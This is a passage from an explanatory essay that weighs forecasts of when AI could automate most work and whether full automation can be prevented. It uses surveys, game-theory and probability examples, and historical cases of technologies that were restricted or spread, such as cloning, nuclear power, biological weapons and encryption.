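In the table, a mild slowdown adds only about three years, and timelines stretch to multiple decades only if the slowdown is severe. This contradicts Erdil's claim that the exact rate of slowdown does not matter because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines.

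Early evidence on revenue has gone against him. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. But one year of growth from a small base cannot rule out a later slowdown, and the internet companies grew quickly for ten years before slowing down.

Erdil's other arguments don't depend on revenue. He thinks a researcher's job is nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves much more than writing code. He also expects shortages of compute and real-world data to stop AI from rapidly improving itself through software alone. He gave only about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months within the next decade without much more compute. And he expects AI to lose much of its cost advantage as it takes on harder work. Computers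 are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at less than tenfold for tasks such as online research. METR's findings at Anthropic weaken his case on research, but a doubling of speed is well short of a tenfold acceleration.

By November 2026 Erdil's dates had also moved earlier. In April 2025 his median for automating remote work alone had been about 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

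### What surveys add

Surveys show no consensus that could settle the matter. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had not thought the question through. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a given year or the year at a given probability.

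People who follow AI forecasting closely expect it sooner. Epoch AI describes a survey of 421 forecasters, mostly early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. At the start of 2025, half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 per cent expected them by 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, at the end of 2025, a combination of questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent.

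The 421 forecasters also predicted specific results for the end of 2025, so their judgement can be checked. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. They expected the three companies' revenue to be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the one-year results give little evidence about which group is right about AGI. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about whether high scores bring AI close to automating real work.

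### A short timeline can still be preventable

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If, for example, TED-AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 on that assumption, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, its overall chance is 35 per cent. Lifland and colleagues do not regard the outcome as fixed, since they want the whole industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement.

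Erdil holds almost the opposite combination of views. He expects full automation later than they do, but he co-wrote an essay for Mechanize that calls it inevitable. Evidence for an early date does not show that nobody could change that date.

An early date leaves less time to act. If governments had a 3 per cent chance each year of agreeing on an effective ban, AI that was two years away would have a 94 per cent chance of arriving first, compared with 54 per cent for AI that was 20 years away. The yearly chance of a ban could also rise quickly if AI began to frighten voters and governments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this, so they gave regulation a 30 per cent chance of derailing transformative AGI once people could see it coming.

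## The economic case that full automation cannot be avoided

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil, the co-founders of Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that physical constraints and economic incentives make it impossible to prevent full automation, meaning machines that can do virtually every job without human workers. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor, which represents full automation.

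Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, the company builds virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to help automate all work. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

### From the order of inventions to full automation

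The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people cannot choose the order in which technologies become possible.
2. Once a technology becomes possible, someone soon invents it, and often several people do so independently.
3. Nobody can prevent a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
4. Machines can in principle do any task, and machines that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them.
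5. A country that does not adopt advanced AI will quickly fall far behind the rest.
6. Full automation will therefore come, and people can choose only whether to hasten it.

Hardly anyone disputes that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people could grind lenses. But many inventions are possible at any given time, and people still have to choose among them. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago gives the example of computer security, where nothing forces people to develop methods of attack before methods of defence. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist people.

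Barnett and colleagues support the claim about prevention with historical cases such as the spread of encryption, and argue that limits on nuclear power and human cloning do not refute it. The claims about invention and competition can be tested separately.

### How common is simultaneous invention?

Simultaneous invention means that different people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

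*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries that more than one person made independently. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Many researchers drop a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, so the historical record misses people who would have succeeded a little later.

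A list of famous cases cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count both:

| Where researchers looked | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
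| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents, disputes decided 1998–2014 | About 0.02% |

The patent figure comes from an old American rule that gave a patent to whoever invented something first, rather than whoever applied first. When two groups claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case to decide between them. It decided only 1,329 such cases in a period when inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications.

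These low rates include many minor ideas. Important ideas attract more people, so more people discover them independently. Papers on proteins that several teams studied independently received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for proteins that only one team studied. If there is a 2.5 per cent chance each year that someone else will discover an idea, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody will do so falls to 12 per cent. New Things Under the Sun concludes that major technologies would probably develop in much the same way without any particular inventor, but that their smaller offshoots might not.

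AGI is one of the most sought-after inventions in the world, so the low averages for papers and patents are a poor guide to it. Merton's explanation in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* is more relevant. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The number of investigators depends on money, careers and laws, which people can change.

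### What the lists leave out

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with others to get 1,546 cases. Kelly reports that the number of discoverers in each case followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly takes this as evidence that inventors are largely interchangeable, but the same distribution implies that people miss some discoveries altogether. If each possible discovery has m independent discoverers on average, the share that nobody makes is:

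P(no discoverer) = e^(−m)

When m is 1, nobody makes 37 per cent of the possible discoveries, exactly one person makes each of another 37 per cent, and two or more people make each of the remaining 26 per cent. When m is 5, people miss fewer than 1 per cent. There can therefore be long lists of simultaneous inventions even when people miss many others. Several well-funded groups are pursuing AGI, which suggests a high m, but the groups are not independent. They use similar methods and chips, so the same technical obstacle or law could stop several of them at once.

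Isolated groups give a better test, because people who read the same journals are likely to have the same ideas. The First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany and its allies, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike as the war went on. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also worked on different subjects. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

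Even when people made the "same" invention, the versions often differed in ways that mattered. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived a formula for the critical mass needed for a nuclear chain reaction. They used different notation and assumptions, and four mostly ignored the formula as mere theory. The other two used it in experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, whose bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly concludes that the general idea of an electric bulb was inevitable but that no particular design was.

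This weakens the Mechanize argument because Barnett and colleagues need historical evidence that AI will take the form of autonomous agents that replace people rather than tools that help them. Simultaneous invention supports only the more general prediction that someone will build very capable AI.

### How soon inventions follow

In Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, Brian Potter tried to measure how long people take to invent something once it becomes possible. He asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate, for each of 190 major inventions, when a skilled team in a well-equipped workshop of the period could first have built a working example.

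Claude gave dates for 166 of the inventions. About 90 per cent appeared within 50 years of the date when they would have been straightforward to build, and 64 per cent within 50 years of the earliest plausible date. The waits have been shorter since 1900, with three quarters of inventions appearing within 10 years of the straightforward date. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the example of the aeroplane, which needed a light, powerful engine. Such engines made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

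An AI model estimated these dates, and Potter calls his conclusions tentative. The list also includes only things that people eventually invented. It leaves out any technology that has been possible for centuries but that nobody has built, so the study cannot show that every possible technology gets invented.

People may also invent something and then make little use of it. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that they could have pushed handcarts. Wheeled transport did reach Mexico eventually, which is consistent with the claim that useful technologies spread in the end, but a delay of many centuries is hard to reconcile with the claim that they do so quickly.

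Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as their example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it existed from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But computing power was only one requirement. Drago notes that Google chose to publish its work on the transformer, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return. Different choices might have delayed GPT-4 further, though nobody knows by how much.

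### Does replacing workers beat helping them?

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the advantage of full automation. A vacuum cleaner or robotic arm helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without anyone present.

A simple comparison shows when replacement becomes cheaper. Let w be a worker's hourly wage, t the hourly cost of an AI tool, and m the number of times more work the person gets done with it. If a machine working alone can do an unaided worker's hour of work for c, a firm saves money by replacing the worker when:

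c < (w + t) ÷ m

If the wage is $30 an hour, the tool costs $2 an hour and output rises fourfold, the right-hand side is ($30 + $2) / 4 = $8. A machine that does the same work would be cheaper than the worker with the tool at $5, but not at $12. As tools improve, m rises and the cost the machine has to undercut keeps falling.

Better tools also reduce what a firm can save by removing the last person. If one supervisor can oversee 100 robots, the $30 hourly wage adds only 30 cents to the hourly cost of each robot. A firm would keep the supervisor if that prevented mistakes costing more than 30 cents per robot per hour. A thousand rooms would then need ten people instead of a thousand, which would be an enormous change in the labour market but not yet full automation.

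If machines work much faster than a supervisor can follow, waiting for approval could cost far more than the supervisor's pay. The economic case for replacing most human labour is therefore strong once machines are cheap and reliable enough, but it is weaker for replacing all of it, especially where mistakes are expensive and speed matters little.

### A game between two firms

Competition can push firms to build a technology even when they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose two firms sell AI tools, and each can either build AI that replaces workers or hold back. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with Firm A's profit first:

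| | Firm B holds back | Firm B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **Firm A builds** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 15 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 6 by building and 2 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both firms therefore build and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because either firm could gain 5 by breaking it while the other kept it.

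An enforceable penalty can make holding back the better choice whatever a rival does. Suppose a firm that builds expects to lose 6 in fines. If its rival holds back, the firm now gets 9 from building and 10 from holding back. If its rival builds, the firm gets 0 from building and 2 from holding back.

The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that regulators catch the firm. To deter both firms here, the expected penalty has to exceed $5 billion. If regulators catch half of all offenders, the fine has to be more than $10 billion. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than $50 billion, which a firm might be unable to pay. With an expected penalty of $4.5 billion, building would still be profitable for one firm but not for both, so one firm would still build the technology.

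The firms could also make a verified agreement. Each holds back as long as inspectors confirm that the other is doing so, and both build permanently if the inspectors find cheating. A cheat earns 15 a year for the n years before discovery and 6 a year afterwards. Let d be the value to a firm today of $1 of profit next year. Keeping the agreement pays if:

10 ≥ 15(1 − dⁿ) + 6dⁿ, or dⁿ ≥ 5/9

A firm that values a dollar next year at 80 cents today would keep the agreement if inspectors took two years to discover cheating, but not if they took three. Fast inspections can therefore make an agreement work even between firms that don't trust each other.

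This result depends on the honest firm being able to catch up. If a secret head start let the cheat earn 15 a year permanently, the honest firm's threat to start building would not deter cheating. Inspectors would have to discover the project before it succeeded, or a government would have to punish the cheat. The problem would be especially serious if AI could rapidly improve itself, because even a short head start might then be decisive.

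The firms' expectations matter too. Suppose that a firm building alone earns only 9, perhaps because customers distrust the new system, while the other profits stay the same. Each firm now prefers to hold back if it is sure that the other will. If p is the probability that the other builds, building is better when:

9(1 − p) + 6p > 10(1 − p) + 2p

This is true when p is more than 20 per cent, so a firm that would otherwise hold back will build if it thinks the chance of its rival building is higher than that. An essay that convinces both firms that full automation is inevitable could help to bring it about, as Fisher and Severini warned about AGI.

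### How strong is the economic pull today?

Revenue is already growing quickly at the companies that sell AI and the chips it needs. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. Nvidia's revenue grew by a similar factor over two years, from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports.

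Companies' spending on data centres also commits them to future growth. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to this spending. These firms have a strong reason to look for large new markets, and the wages employers pay are the largest.

So far, the effect on the wider economy is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the data-centre boom had added to American output. By the third quarter of 2026, the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. Including the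 accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimated gain to about 0.6 per cent.

These figures measure the effect of extra spending, not how much more work people get done with AI. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on productivity and employment appeared small. American productivity growth had risen, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. The economists still think large and lasting gains are likely. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic interpretation, in which firms spend years reorganising around a new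 technology before they gain much from it, and began to see the benefits in 2025.

The claim that a country which abstains from AI will quickly fall behind depends on how much AI adds to growth. If AI adds half a percentage point to other countries' yearly growth, a country that abstains for five years ends up about 2.5 per cent behind. If AI adds 10 percentage points, the others end up with about 60 per cent more output. The evidence so far is closer to the lower figure, so a pause of a few years would not yet be economically ruinous. Barnett and colleagues are writing about much more capable AI, for which the higher figure may be more realistic. A military advantage could also matter long before the economic gap became large.

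### Can policy favour tools over replacement?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the incentive to automate comes partly from policy. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they distinguish machines that take over existing tasks from those that make workers more productive or create new tasks for them. They think American firms automate too much, partly because the tax system favours investment in machines over employment. They also blame executives who see labour mainly as a cost and researchers who aim to match human abilities. They want governments to tax labour and machines more equally and to fund research into technology that helps workers.

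The argument that automation can be avoided is strongest for what Acemoglu calls "so-so" automation, such as self-checkout tills, which saves a firm money without raising productivity much. Where a machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker, a change in taxes could lead the firm to keep the worker.

Taxes on machines would have less effect if machines were getting cheaper quickly. Suppose a firm pays 25 per cent tax on top of wages but only 5 per cent on top of the cost of machines. Taxing both equally would make machines about 19 per cent more expensive relative to workers. But if the cost of machines halved every year, that increase would be cancelled out in about three months.

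Acemoglu and Johnson have a good reply, which is that how fast each technology improves also depends on policy. If more researchers work on tools for people, those tools will improve faster. Drago gives renewable energy as an example. Governments subsidised solar panels and wind turbines when they could not compete with fossil fuels, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as they sold more. Drago expects a large market for AI that helps people keep up with automation, and thinks this AI would improve in the same way.

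The comparison with energy has a weakness. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, so a customer loses little by switching. AI tools are an equally good substitute for autonomous machines only if the person using them does not slow the work down much. Subsidies could keep tools competitive for longer, especially where workers have local knowledge or customers want to deal with a person, but they would probably not be enough where a machine could do the whole job faster, better and much more cheaply.

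Drago also objects that the Mechanize theory is unfalsifiable. If people abandon a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantage was too small. If people only delay it, that also fits the theory. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to judge how large a technology's advantage was before knowing whether people had prevented it, and set a deadline for its arrival.

Drago is less convincing when he argues that people who believed automation was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to achieve it. Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten full automation but cannot prevent it. Someone who holds that view and wants the benefits sooner can hire engineers without contradicting themselves.

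### Could slow organisations hold automation back?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years.

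Factories went through something similar with electricity. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that manufacturers had arranged their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electric power made a different layout possible, but owners had to redesign the factory to benefit from it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a reason to doubt that today's systems could do every job, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

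Their argument about organisations mainly concerns how fast people will use AI, not whether anyone will build machines that can do every job. A defender of Mechanize could add that new firms don't have to reorganise, because they can design their work around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. This is plausible for software or accounting, but a new drug company still has to run clinical trials, and a new hospital still needs a licence.

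Slow adoption also weakens the pressure on countries that hesitate. If rivals need 20 years to reorganise around AI, a government that waits three years gives up only a small part of the benefit, and it has more time to notice problems and negotiate with other governments.

### From profitable to unstoppable

If machines that do most human work become possible and cheap, someone could very likely profit from them, so people will try to build them. The claim that they will succeed whatever anyone does is much stronger. It requires that there always be at least one capable group that is willing to build the machines and that no penalty or agreement can stop.

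An international ban is less likely to hold when more groups are able to build the technology. Suppose each group has a 10 per cent chance of evading the ban, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that none evades it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five groups but only about 0.5 per cent for 50. A national law has a more obvious gap, because foreign firms remain free to build even if it deters every firm at home.

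Only a handful of companies can now afford the largest training runs, which makes a ban more feasible than it would be for something anyone could build in a workshop. But if the cost of training a given system fell threefold a year, a system that cost $10 billion today would cost about $14 million in six years, and many more groups could afford it. To last, a ban would have to cover progressively smaller projects or slow the fall in costs, for example by restricting research and chip sales. Barnett and colleagues are right that economic incentives would keep working against such a ban, but how long it held would also depend on how well governments enforced it.

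## Technologies that societies held back and technologies they did not

Governments have restricted valuable technologies before, and some of those restrictions have lasted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mainly affect others.

Societies have at least partly held back human cloning, gene-edited babies, biological weapons and, in the United States, nuclear power. They largely failed to hold back industrial machinery, strong encryption and nuclear weapons.

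### Cloned and gene-edited babies

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have been very dangerous. Many countries soon banned reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person.

The United Nations spent four years trying to agree on a worldwide ban on human cloning and failed. The United States wanted to prohibit all of it, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. According to UN News (2005), Britain, France, Russia and India regretted that countries had not agreed to a ban on reproductive cloning alone, since they might want to allow medical cloning. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34.

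No one has produced a verified cloned baby since, although the methods have improved. American researchers grew cloned human embryos in 2008, and a Chinese team cloned two monkeys in 2018. National laws, medical danger and the disapproval of other scientists have so far been enough to hold back reproductive cloning without a treaty.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2021 Chinese criminal law has allowed sentences of up to seven years for implanting edited or cloned embryos. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries prohibit heritable editing.

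The ban is now under more pressure. He Jiankui used the standard form of CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause large accidental changes. A newer method, base editing, changes one DNA letter at a time, and two studies in 2026 used it on human embryos with much greater precision. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos, although American law bars using edited embryos to create babies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three other start-ups were considering similar work in 2025. One of them closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, not because of the law.

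### Nuclear power in the United States

After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration's energy independence plan called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Fewer than 100 reactors operate in the United States today, although no national law banned new ones. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes the shortfall mainly to safety rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Protesters also stopped individual projects, including one at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and later founded national organisations.

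Between 1978 and 2013, no one in the United States started building a reactor that was later completed. The next two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had a budget of $14 billion. They cost $35 billion and took seven years longer than planned, as their former project director wrote in the Washington Examiner.

AI Impacts estimates that, under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so switching a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save:

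4 billion × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

That is about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity. Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year. These benefits are large, but the country could do without them because coal and gas met its demand for electricity.

Other countries made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that American nuclear output has been flat for two decades while China's has grown by almost 800 per cent from a low base. He calls the rise in American costs a policy choice, because some countries avoided a similar rise. The American slowdown may be ending, since technology companies want nuclear power for their data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that local opposition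 could still hinder a revival.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no system of inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The Soviet government signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology, ran much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris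 Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

A superpower therefore broke the ban for well over a decade, and other countries could not prove it. The convention had more success elsewhere. The United States did not restart its programme, and no government now admits to having biological weapons. But countries may have given up little by renouncing them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, and the superpowers already had nuclear weapons.

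### Machinery, encryption and nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues use Britain's ban on exporting machinery as an example of failed control. They date the ban to the early nineteenth century, but Parliament outlawed the export of textile machinery in 1774 and had restricted the emigration of skilled craftsmen since 1719. Samuel Slater, who had learned how Richard Arkwright's spinning machines worked as an apprentice, left for the United States in 1789. Officials could search luggage for machines and drawings, but Slater had memorised the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

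In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials usually approved only weak versions with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes, but would take about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with a warrant decrypt messages, but hardly anyone bought it. The government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000.

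The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Efforts to stop the weapons from spreading have worked much better than this list suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and finds that most were abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

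### Comparing the seven cases

Four features might explain why some restrictions lasted and others didn't. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Technology | Substitutes | Size and speed of advantage | Ease of detecting violations | Scarce input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Other ways to have children | Small, slow | Low | Donated eggs, specialists | No verified births |
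| Heritable gene editing | Embryo screening, for most couples | Large for a few families, slow for a country | Low | Embryos, specialists | One known experiment led to births |
| US nuclear power | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Moderate, over decades | High | Reactor parts, fuel | Growth stopped in one country |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Uncertain | Very low | None | Open programmes ended, a secret one grew |
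| Textile machinery | Only much slower hand work | Large, over years | Low | Skilled workers | Spread abroad within about 20 years |
| Strong encryption | None as secure | Large, immediate | Very low | None | Controls collapsed by 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons | None, except a powerful ally | Very large, immediate | Medium | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nine countries have them |

Determinists conclude that restraint lasts only where a good substitute exists or the advantage comes slowly, and the cases in the table fit this well. Barnett and colleagues attribute the restraint on nuclear power to its substitutes. They attribute the restraint on cloning to its slow benefits, since a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, and cloning became feasible only about a generation ago.

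How easily a technology can be detected and how scarce its inputs are help explain how far it spreads after a ban fails, though they do not predict whether a ban will hold. Making nuclear bomb fuel takes large plants that inspectors can look for, and few countries have managed it. By contrast, anyone with a computer could copy the encryption program PGP.

Governments can also create substitutes. Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably all build nuclear weapons, but they rely on an American promise to defend them. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s without an alliance, though it may have expected American help in a war. Determinists can count these cases as evidence for their rule, but the rule then allows policy to make a difference, because governments decided to offer and accept that protection.

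### Are economic incentives as strong as they look?

Grace (2022), a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces against those choices are weaker than many assume. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for ethical or safety reasons, including genetically modified food, fracking and geoengineering. She also notes that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without any agreement. For example, the United Nations failed to agree on a binding ban on human cloning, but countries passed similar laws.

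People can also neglect a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. Penicillin shows that a large benefit does not always attract investment quickly, but it fits the determinist view that useful technologies arrive in the end.

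AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from detailed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might cost $1 billion to $10 billion and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier, but researchers ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines.

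AI Impacts attributes this caution partly to how people judge regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Social norms matter too, though they can change quickly. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than 20-fold in two years.

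The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. No company can charge the world for a cooler climate, and a vaccine maker does not receive the value of every life it saves. The people who resisted some of these "temptations" may therefore have had much less to gain than society as a whole. AI companies can charge for almost everything their systems do, so the incentive to build AI is probably stronger.

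### How much can seven cases prove?

The determinist rule fits all seven cases, but its defenders had already discussed five of them when they proposed it. Testing a rule on the same cases used to choose it proves little. If a feature had nothing to do with the results and applied to three of the seven technologies at random, it would have a 1 in 35 chance of applying to exactly the three failures, because there are 35 ways to pick three out of seven. Someone who tried 20 unrelated features of this kind would have about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

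The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. Maas points out that the dangerous weapons governments built are well known, while the ones they decided against are obscure. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. For centuries people in England built no mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmill case is hard for determinists to explain, because sawing by hand was a poor substitute and there was no such law.

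Longer lists can also mistake ordinary failures for restraint, because people abandon many technologies for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that petrol cars were more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range, so buyers may have chosen petrol cars for practical reasons.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need proper study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than ten plausible cases beyond the three it has investigated. A fair test would be to draw a random sample from such a list and have people who don't know the outcomes rate each technology's substitutes and advantages. The seven cases show that people can sometimes refuse a valuable technology, but without such a test they can't establish a reliable rule about which ones people can refuse.

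### When competition leaves little choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. People have many choices over a few years or within one organisation, but military and economic competition can narrow those choices over long periods and among many rival states. Societies that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger tend to expand or be copied, while those that refuse tend to lose wealth, influence or independence.

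This process can be very slow. If two economies start out equal and a technology adds g to one country's yearly growth rate, the country that refuses it will have half its rival's output after:

t = ln 2 ÷ g

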